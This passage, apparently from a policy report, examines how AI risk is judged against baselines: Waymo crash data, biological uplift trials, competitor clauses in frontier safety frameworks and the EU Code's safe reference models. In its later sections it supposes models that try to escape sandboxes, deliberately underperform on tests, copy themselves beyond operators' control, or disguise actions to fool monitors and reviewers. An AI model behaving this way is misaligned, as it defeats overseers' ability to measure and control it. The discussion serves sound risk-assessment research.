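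At that rate, average drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but average drivers would also have none about a third of the time. Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that its rate was lower.

Even a very safe fleet will eventually be involved in some fatal crashes, if only because other drivers will hit its cars. If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes were half the human rate, its cars would need to drive about 1.2 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. If the rate were only 20% lower, they would need more than 8 billion miles, about 30 times as far as they had driven by June 2026. By then the company would have changed its software many times, and the early miles might be weak evidence of how safe the current version is.

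Researchers therefore use serious injuries, which are about ten times as common as fatal crashes, and assume that deaths follow the same pattern. This assumption is probably reasonable for ordinary collisions, but less reliable for rare accidents that happen to driverless cars and not to human drivers.

### What an average rate hides

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall report, the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Most human drivers would have gotten out to check on her. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month.

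In a table of crash rates, this would count as one injury crash, the same as a collision at a traffic light that bruised someone's shoulder. If a fault like this injured someone once every 100 million miles, a rate of 0.67 per million miles would rise only to 0.68, too small a change for anyone to notice. But every car in the fleet has the same software, whereas human drivers don't all pick up the same bad habit at once. If new circumstances made that fault more common, or an update introduced another, hundreds of cars could begin to fail in the same way on the same day.

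Outsiders couldn't have calculated Cruise's crash rate from its reports in any case. Waymo is the only company in the IIHS study that publishes its full driverless mileage, so the comparison covers the company most willing to have its record checked, and we can infer little from it about Waymo's competitors.

An average improvement can also come partly from causes other than better driving. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody in them, because robotaxis often drive empty between customers. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car had passengers. Some of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from having fewer people in the car to hurt. That is still a benefit, but it could disappear if the empty driving adds enough traffic.

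### Experiments on biological uplift

Biological attacks are too rare to count the way police count crashes, so researchers test whether AI helps people with the steps an attack would require. They call the improvement "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it.

An uplift trial compares separate groups because people who had already done a task without AI could use what they learned when they repeated it with AI. Researchers recruit volunteers and divide them, usually at random, into a group with only the internet and a group with the internet and an AI model. Both groups get the same tasks, and ideally the people who score the results don't know who had AI. If the groups were alike at the start, any difference too large to be chance is probably due to AI.

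*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarizes the first two well-known trials, which came out in January 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 improved their accuracy slightly at most, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The research organization RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with AI models from the summer of 2023 and some without, and found no significant difference between their plans. With so few teams, even a fairly large benefit could easily have gone undetected.

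### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most realistic trial so far took place in a laboratory in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a biologist produces a virus. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters turned off.

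The main measure was whether people finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting success by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Other measures looked better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. An analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight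 than the main result, but it probably gives a better idea of the effect than nine successes can.

The trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and professional forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a near doubling. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

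Over the weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups said YouTube was their most useful source.

This seemed to support the view that laboratory work depends on skills people can't learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations and found another explanation. In one of the core tasks, 12 people in the AI group succeeded. The original analysis suggested that 56 had planned correctly, which implied that most of them failed at the practical work. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate for the practical part from 21% to as much as 41%. Those 29 may also have been better in the laboratory than the rest, so 41%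 could overstate how well the others would have done with a workable plan. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

The trial is therefore a good measurement of what AI could do for novices in mid-2025, but a poor guide to what it can do now. Companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to an essay by one of the trial's authors published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. This problem will be hard to avoid, because a rigorous trial takes months and companies often release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it.

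The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year and using cheaper tests in between. If a trial later reveals a problem, the company can tighten the model's safeguards. This seems sensible for a model that stays on the company's computers, but it doesn't work for an open-weight model, which the company can't take back.

### Different tasks, different answers

A second trial used models from the same period and found a large effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, well above 1. Novices with AI also outscored experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

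The trial also had few participants. Ten people without a scientific background did the written problems, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and 47 people with technical training did the programming problems, usually one problem each. Many answers from a few people can give a precise average for those people, but they are weaker evidence about novices in general. The AI models alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that people with more practice could get more out of the same models.

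Both results can be true, because a model can help a lot with answering questions and much less with a laboratory procedure, where a person also has to notice that something has gone wrong. A company's product would seem harmless if the company reported only the laboratory trial, and dangerous if it reported only the trial on a computer. The laboratory result is more relevant to the risk of an attack, although even that trial left out many obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

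The largest trial lies between the two. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon, had 527 participants write plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had only a search engine, another had an AI model from the start, and a third began with only a search engine and improved its plans with the model on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

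Before collecting the data, Gupta and colleagues defined "material" uplift as a statistically significant improvement equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale. The improvement also had to appear both in plans written from scratch with AI and in plans revised with it. They found no material uplift in biology. Only the radiological plans met the standard, and Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model until the uplift was no longer material.

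Setting the rule in advance prevents researchers from choosing a threshold that suits the result. But the rule is demanding. A model that greatly helped people starting from nothing but did little for people who already had a plan would not meet it. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' opinions of what would work.

The study also shows why a comparison can be more informative than a test of the model alone. Experts judged the model's instruction to be expert-level in 19% of the biology cases, nearly double the 10% warning level set by Gupta and colleagues. Yet the biology plans written with the model were not materially better than those written with a search engine. Someone who had tested only the model's answers might have concluded that it was dangerous.

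### Losing the group without AI

All these trials depend on a group that doesn't use AI, and such groups are becoming hard to find. Search engines now put AI-written answers at the top of the page. Hong and colleagues blocked these answers, along with every chatbot they knew of, on the participants' computers and on the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI. Zhang and colleagues told participants to use a search setting without AI answers, but admit they can't rule out cheating.

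If people in the control group secretly use AI, the trial underestimates how much AI helps. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 10% to 30%. If a quarter of the control group uses it, that group's success rate becomes 15%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 15. If everybody in the control group uses it, the measured uplift is zero, however much AI helps.

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had worked on uplift studies in biology and other fields. The researchers described shifting baselines and real-world settings that are hard to isolate from AI. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and three were not expected to be published, for secrecy or security reasons.

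Strictly blocking AI prevents cheating in the control group, but it also leaves that group with an internet that people no longer use. Comparing against such a group can show how much AI has added in total, but not how much one more model would add. People may also get worse at searching without AI as they lose practice, which would make AI seem more helpful each year even if the models stayed the same.

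Researchers could reuse old control groups instead. The METR essay argues that the laboratory trial established a baseline for what novices can do, which experts had disagreed about. But 5 successes out of 76 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 15%, so if 12% of people succeeded with AI in a later trial, that might be a fourfold increase or no increase at all. Testing a larger control group soon would give researchers a more precise baseline that they could use for years.

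Some companies have already dropped the AI-free group. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another company's model. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because two equally helpful models will produce scores similar to each other whether they help a great deal or not at all. Low scores in both groups might suggest that neither model was much use, but with 20 people and one extreme result, even that would be uncertain.

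### Why the car data are more conclusive

The Waymo comparison is strong because it counts injuries, which are the harm itself and mean much the same thing whether a person or a computer was driving. In biology, researchers have to choose a substitute for the harm, and the three recent trials used finished laboratory work, correct answers and experts' opinions of a plan. One trial found that AI helps with biology, one found that it doesn't, and one was inconclusive.

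Huge numbers of people still drive, so researchers can measure the human crash rate, though people disagree about which streets to include. Biology researchers have to create a control group and keep it from using AI for weeks. A control group was easier to set up in the Swedish mammography trial, because hospitals could have two radiologists read the scans as they had before.

The largest difference is in the number of events. Waymo's injury comparison is based on about 180 crashes, where average drivers would have had more than 1,000, so an error of 10% or 20% in the benchmark would not change the conclusion. The main laboratory result is based on nine people. Robotaxis produce data on every trip, whereas the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. Adding participants should cost less than that, since most of the costs are fixed according to the METR essay,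 which describes skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. For fatal crashes, though, the car data also include too few events. The outcome is clear and the control group is enormous, but Waymo drove only 50 million miles in the IIHS study, so seeing no deaths would not be very surprising.

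## When AI models are compared with other AI models

Reflection compared Beam with another company's model, and everyone in its trial used AI. Several larger developers now reason similarly about their safeguards. The earlier model in such a comparison is often only months old, and the result depends heavily on which model the evaluator picks.

Suppose a company finds that its new model tries to escape a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, in 4% of trials. Its model from last spring also tried in 4% of trials, and its model from the year before tried in 40%. The new model is no safer than last spring's, but it tries to escape a tenth as often as the older one. Neither comparison shows whether 4% is low enough.

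In this example, the baseline becomes stricter over time because newer models behave better. For dangerous abilities, the baseline tends to become looser, because each more capable model adds to the danger that people treat as already present.

### A baseline that rises with every release

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. One company's release therefore changes the baseline for all the others. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which kind of baseline they used.

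Suppose three companies follow a rule that no new model may raise the yearly chance of some disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points above what existing models make possible. Each company releases four models a year, and every model adds the full 0.1 points. After a year the chance has risen by 1.2 points, although every company followed the rule. If the companies had instead promised to keep the chance within 0.5 points of its level before AI, the sixth release would have exceeded that limit about halfway through the year.

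The first rule limits the size of each step but not the number of steps. A company whose model would add 0.3 points can't release it straight away, but it can release two weaker versions first and then the full model, each 0.1 points above the last. An annual limit for the whole industry would prevent this, but somebody would have to estimate the total and divide the allowance among competitors.

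Comparing new AI models with earlier ones also allows predicate creep, and it can happen faster than with medical devices. Manufacturers of surgical mesh typically cited predicates that were several years old, while an AI model can become part of the baseline within weeks. Older models also stay in use, so a criminal can combine last year's model with this year's.

Developers can't take back a model they have released openly, so the drift is hard to reverse. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore argues that developers should not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one, and calls the practice a slippery slope.

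*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest, because if every release passed its own test, no company has an obvious reason to be the first to reduce it.

A company can avoid the drift by fixing its baseline at a past date, and two companies do this for some of their most serious thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three tiers of chemical and biological danger. A model reaches the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic considers whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop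 new biological or chemical weapons, and its baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Even so, OpenAI's lowest tier has an undated baseline, covering models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". A model seems to fit both tiers if it helps a novice far more than the tools of 2021 did but hardly more than today's search results, with their AI-written answers. The sensible reading is that the higher tier applies, and OpenAI could remove the doubt by dating both baselines.

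A fixed baseline helps a company decide how dangerous a model is, but the company still has to choose its safeguards. When making that choice, several companies have considered what their competitors do.

### Clauses about competitors

A frontier safety framework describes which abilities would make a developer's model dangerous and how the developer would respond. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published one. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

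The most detailed clause is in the section on marginal risk in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company added in April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then reduce its own safeguards in that area, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms what the other developer has done
- judges that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
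- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

The last condition is weaker than it looks. If a rival's safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests, a company whose own safeguards stop 99% could weaken them until they stop only 51% and still be more protective than the rival. Whether the clause is safe therefore depends mostly on the second condition. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

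Anthropic's policies of October 2024 and May 2025 had a looser clause, which could apply even before a rival had built a dangerous model. If a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Its original 2023 policy had allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with government authorities.

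Acting on a forecast is risky because doing so can help make the forecast true. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Two companies could each weaken their safeguards because they expect the other to, even if neither would have done so first.

The other four clauses are less explicit. The table gives them as Williams and colleagues found them in October 2025.

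| Company | How competitors' models come in |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | It may adjust the security of a model that is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model is "critical" only if a threat scenario would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It measures what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
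| Amazon | It looks for a material increase over public research or existing tools, which might include other models |

Google DeepMind had gone further in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still interpreted the September version as allowing the company to justify releases by their marginal risk relative to competitors, and lowered the company's score for defining an acceptable level of risk. Every company in that assessment scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. This matters because a clear upper limit on total risk would stop the drift, no matter how the companies compared their models.

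Meta's test has a logical problem when two companies each have a model that would enable the same attack. Removing one model would not prevent the attack, because the other would still enable it. If both companies used Meta's test, neither would classify its model as critical.

Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could truthfully say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it because of a rival might be in an even worse position, since it could hardly claim not to have foreseen the danger.

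### Would the total risk really stay the same?

The companies' reasoning is sometimes right. If criminals can easily download a model that explains how to break into hospital computers, a second company that blocks the same explanation may mostly inconvenience honest security researchers. OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's unsafe release limits how much its own safeguards can reduce risk. Safeguards also take time and money, and Williams and colleagues suspect that companies fear falling behind, though none of the frameworks gives this as a reason. (They add that a reputation for safety can also attract customers and staff.)

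There is a partial precedent in biology. If several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low. But those laboratories are under strict government oversight, unlike AI developers. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

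Before a company can rely on the argument, it has to know that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own. Developers find it hard to judge how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it was unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company that is unsure about a rival's model could instead remove safeguards, especially if it believes the rival's advertising.

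The company also has to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals may keep some safeguards secret, and others are hard to detect by using the model. Different methods can also protect equally well. Companies have sometimes tested one another's models, which could help. But they seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work, and they may tend to overrate their own and underrate their rivals'.

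Even if the company gets both judgments right, lowering its safeguards would leave the total risk of deliberate misuse unchanged only if attackers knew about the riskier model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

An invented example shows why the first two matter. Suppose 1,000 people would use a chatbot to commit some crime if it would help them. They all use Company A's popular chatbot, which refuses. Company B's obscure chatbot would help, but only 200 of them know this and would take the trouble to install it. If Company A lowers its safeguards to Company B's level, the number of people who get help rises from 200 to 1,000, even though the same help was already available.

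The third condition fails if the models have different strengths. One might be better at writing an attack program and the other at working out why it doesn't run. A criminal who can use both without restrictions may finish an attack that would have been impossible with either model alone.

Accidents are a simpler case because they don't depend on anyone looking for the riskiest model. Even if Company B's chatbot already gives dangerous health advice, Company A puts its own users at risk when it weakens its safeguards. The same is true of chatbots that assist suicide attempts or make mental illness worse.

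The argument is weakest for models that might escape human control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is almost 2% if the risks are independent. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behavior or exchange code.

So the argument works best for deliberate misuse when the rival's model is well known, easy to use and at least as capable at every step. A popular open-weight model might sometimes meet these conditions. Even then, each company estimates its own effect by assuming that the others stay as they are. If one developer abandons its safeguards and five others respond at the same time, each of the five may correctly estimate its own small effect without anyone having estimated their combined effect.

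### How much does one more developer add?

Critics object that companies can't excuse much by appealing to marginal risk, because only a handful of them build frontier models. If five companies build them and the total risk is unacceptable, a fifth of that risk is probably unacceptable too.

This is roughly right when each developer's risk is small but not when it is large, because a disaster that has already happened can't happen again. The table assumes that each developer independently has the same chance of causing one.

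| Chance per developer | Total with four developers | Total with five | Added by the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 3.1 points |

In the first row, the fifth developer adds about 20% of the total risk. In the second, it adds only about 3%, although its model is 50 times as dangerous as in the first. If all five developers use the same technique and the main uncertainty is whether that technique is safe, the fifth adds even less, because its model would probably fail only if the others did.

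The correction therefore weakens the critics' arithmetic but helps their case. The higher the overall risk, the more easily each developer can show that withdrawing alone would achieve little. In the second row, each of the five could truthfully say this, yet the chance of disaster would fall from 97% to zero if they all withdrew. A calculation that changes one company's behavior and holds the rest fixed can't show the benefit of an agreement among all of them.

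The best reply is that safety-minded developers justify their work by the belief that their presence makes the others safer, not by how little harm they add. Suppose a fifth developer joins four that each have a 1% risk, and its safety research lowers the risk to 0.7% for each of the five. The total risk falls from 3.9% to 3.5%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises each company's risk to 1.3%, the total rises to 6.3%. The reply is coherent, but it depends on an effect on other companies that nobody has measured.

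### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic has since built its policy around this kind of reasoning. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. The first version had included a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, the research center where Williams and colleagues work. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July no longer has the clause about lowering safeguards or the general commitment to which that clause was an exception.

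Anthropic argues that total risk depends on many developers. It says that if one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

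In place of the old clause, the policy has rules for arguing from marginal risk. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the company's own contribution is limited. If it judges that the risk from the industry is high and goes ahead partly because of what competitors are doing, its published risk report has to:

- compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors
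- explain how the comparison affected its assessment
- describe the benefits of going ahead
- describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

These rules let outsiders read the argument from comparison, apart from any redactions, which makes it much easier to criticize. They don't limit how much total risk Anthropic may accept. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

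The policy also uses comparison to raise standards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic makes two further commitments about models that could automate AI research. If it has a clear lead in building one, it will delay until it can either make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has that lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

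Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when developers are most tempted to use marginal risk as an excuse. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

OpenAI's clause has probably survived. The *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the *Preparedness Framework* in use and treats the two together as describing the company's practices. The newer document also commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. This commitment is easy to reconcile with the clause if the acceptable level is fixed, because the clause would then allow weaker safeguards only if the remaining risk stayed within that level. The commitment adds little if the acceptable level can rise when a competitor behaves badly.

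### Safe reference models in the EU

The European Union has its own rules for comparing one model with another. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

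That chapter covers "systemic" risks, which include large cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. For each of these risks separately, a developer can treat an existing model as a safe reference model if it meets three requirements:

1. The model was on the market before the chapter was published, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
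2. The developer knows enough about how the model works, what it can do, how it tends to behave and what safeguards it has. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risk is unacceptable.

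A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way it could cause the harm. Its scores on relevant benchmarks, which measure dangerous abilities, must all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. And the developer must know of nothing, including any difference between the models, that suggests a material increase in risk. Where information is missing or measurements are imprecise, the developer must allow a wide enough safety margin.

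A developer whose model qualifies no longer has to:

- have independent outside experts evaluate the model for that risk before release
- give outside evaluators free access to it for that risk after release
- update its report to the AI Office every six months, provided the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified
- publish a summary of the report.

The developer still has to assess the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable and show the AI Office why the comparison is justified. This makes the rule much narrower than 510(k) clearance, where equivalence can replace direct evidence of safety. But the exemptions remove most of the outside scrutiny, which is the best check on whether the two models are alike. A developer can honestly know of no important difference because nobody independent has looked for one.

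| | 510(k) clearance | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Older products that can serve without a full assessment | Preamendment devices | Models on the market before the chapter appeared |
| Differences allowed | New technology, if the device is as safe and raises no different questions of safety | No material increase in risk, and benchmark scores no higher |
| If the predecessor proves unsafe | The newer device generally keeps its clearance | The developer has six months to find another reference or meet all the requirements |

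The exemption for older models resembles the one for preamendment devices, but it is probably less dangerous. Older AI models are usually less capable, so a new model that scores no higher can't be very capable either. The rule will therefore mostly help smaller and cheaper models, and seldom a company's most powerful new one. But the danger also depends on how a model behaves, and an older model may behave much worse than a newer one without a benchmark of ability detecting it. A low score can also mislead if a model recognizes the test and deliberately does badly.

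Some creep is still possible. A model that qualifies by comparison still goes through the Code's assessment, though without the outside evaluators, so it can apparently become the reference for the next model. The Code also lets a developer disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk, and many such increases could add up along a chain of references. The AI Office could largely prevent this by asking developers to compare each new model with the first model in the chain as well as the latest.

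The six-month rule improves on device law. Meshes cleared on the basis of ProteGen could stay on sale after its recall, and manufacturers could keep citing it to clear new ones. Under the Code, a developer can't rely indefinitely on a reference that has lost its status. But six months is a long time in AI, and the newer model can stay on the market during that period unless its own risk turns out to be unacceptable.

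Outsiders may find it hard to tell how often companies use the exemption, because the justification goes to the AI Office and a model that qualifies needs no published summary. A short public notice naming the model and its reference would reveal little of commercial value.

The requirements for a reference model at least prevent a developer from justifying its own risks by pointing to a reckless competitor. A competitor's newer model can be used as the reference only if it has passed its own assessment, and few companies will share their parameters. Williams and colleagues still thought it unclear whether the Code lets companies judge safety risks relative to their competitors.

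The Code does allow such a comparison for protection against theft. A model is exempt from the security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This is plausible because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But a model can be worse overall and still be better at one dangerous task, such as designing toxins. The free model also doesn't have to be a safe reference model, so if a company publishes a very capable model with no safeguards, every weaker model becomes exempt.

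## Capabilities that have no predecessor

Under the EU Code, a developer can't rely on a safe reference model if the developer foresees a materially different way for the new model to cause harm. This exclusion is sensible because an argument from comparison needs something to compare with. But people can mean several things when they say that nothing like a system existed before, and comparison still works in some of those cases.

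Sometimes people already did a task that no earlier product could do. Device law counts only devices as predicates, so a program that writes radiology reports could lack a predicate even though radiologists have written them for more than a century. A hospital can still use its radiologists as a good baseline. It can give the same 500 scans to the program and to its radiologists, then ask other radiologists to grade the reports without knowing who wrote them. This would show how often each makes serious mistakes, though it might miss failures that radiologists never have, such as an update that changes the wording of every report overnight.

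Sometimes people could already do the task, but it was so slow or took such rare skill that they did very little of it. Imagine a government that wants to find its critics by reading private messages. People in the country send 500 million messages a day, and the government employs 2,000 officers who each read 1,000 a day, or 0.4% of the messages in total. It then buys an AI program that is exactly as accurate as an officer and reads everything. The program is no worse than the officers on any given message, but the government now reads 250 times as many messages.

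Evaluators can measure that change by comparing totals, but the comparison can't show that the change is acceptable. People may have put up with the officers because there were so few, and nobody had thought of the officers' wages as a safeguard.

Sometimes an AI system can do something that nobody could do before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* makes a similar distinction between the existing risks that frontier AI amplifies and the "qualitatively novel challenges" it brings. The usual example is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, perhaps by copying itself to computers they don't manage, and they can't stop it. This could not happen before anyone built AI systems that could make and carry out plans.

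### Why a baseline of zero saves no work

Comparison usually saves work because the unknown quantities cancel out. Take the risk of some crime that an AI model might make easier:

risk = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds

Nobody knows how many people will try, and this is the hardest part of the risk to estimate. But if an uplift trial shows that AI raises the chance of success from 5% to 10%, the risk doubles whether ten people try or ten thousand, assuming that AI doesn't also lead more people to try. The evaluator can therefore learn how much AI increases the risk without estimating the number of people.

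Now suppose that the crime was impossible without AI, and that AI raises the chance of success from 0% to 10%. The evaluator can't express this increase as a multiple, because no multiple of zero gives 10%. The evaluator can still subtract the old risk from the new one, but the old risk is zero, so the marginal risk equals the absolute risk. That risk again depends on how many people will try, which is unknown.

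Rates per use are an even worse basis for comparison. Before AI agents existed, there were no agent tasks and no losses of control, so the earlier rate per task is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An evaluator can still compare losses of control per year.

For loss of control, an evaluator would therefore have to estimate something like the following chain. All the numbers are invented.

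| Quantity | Value | How well an evaluator could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the company's AI agents do in a year | 10 million | Very well, from the company's records |
| Share of tasks in which the model tries to evade control | 1 in 100,000 | Fairly well, if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use |
| Share of those attempts that the company misses | 1 in 100 | Roughly, from staged attempts |
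| Chance that a missed attempt leads to a lasting loss of control | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million | Hardly at all |

The company would miss about one attempt a year, so the yearly risk is somewhere between 0.0001% and 1%, a 10,000-fold range.

A comparison with last year's model can still help. If the new model tries to evade control half as often and nothing else has changed, the risk is half what it was. But the range is then 0.5% to 0.00005%, which is proportionally as wide as before. The company has a reason to prefer the new model, but the comparison doesn't show that either model is safe enough.

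### Splitting a new ability into familiar parts

An evaluator who can't find a predecessor for a whole system may look for one for each part. A rogue AI system is a bit like a computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, and a bit like a dishonest employee, who abuses his access. Companies have dealt with both for decades. The FDA accepts similar reasoning for bedside monitors built from familiar instruments.

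Judging each part of a system by its own predecessor works when the parts are separate. But the rogue AI system combines two predecessors, the computer worm and the dishonest employee, and each has a limit that the other lacks. An ordinary worm spreads quickly but keeps using the same tricks, so engineers can study and block it. A dishonest employee can change his plans, but there is only one of him, and the police can arrest him. A system that copies itself and also changes its plans has neither limit, so adding the usual damage from worms to the usual damage from dishonest employees would miss most of the danger.

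Safeguards can fail together. Suppose an automatic monitor and a human reviewer each miss 1 in 100 attempts by employees to steal data. If their misses are independent, only 1 in 10,000 attempts gets past both. But an AI model that is good at making its actions look innocent might fool the reviewer whenever it fools the monitor, and then the figure is 1 in 100. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies.

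Testing every combination of abilities is seldom practical. Ten abilities can be tested individually with ten tests, but they form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs. Different models can also be combined, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that evaluating models one at a time can make the risk look disproportionately low.

Treating every combination as new would be silly. A phone with a camera, for example, didn't need its own theory of risk. A reasonable test is whether one part removes a limit that used to keep another part safe. People who know why the earlier product was safe can often answer that without any numbers. The makers of the Therac-25 apparently didn't know why its predecessors were safe.

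### What the FDA does with a new kind of device

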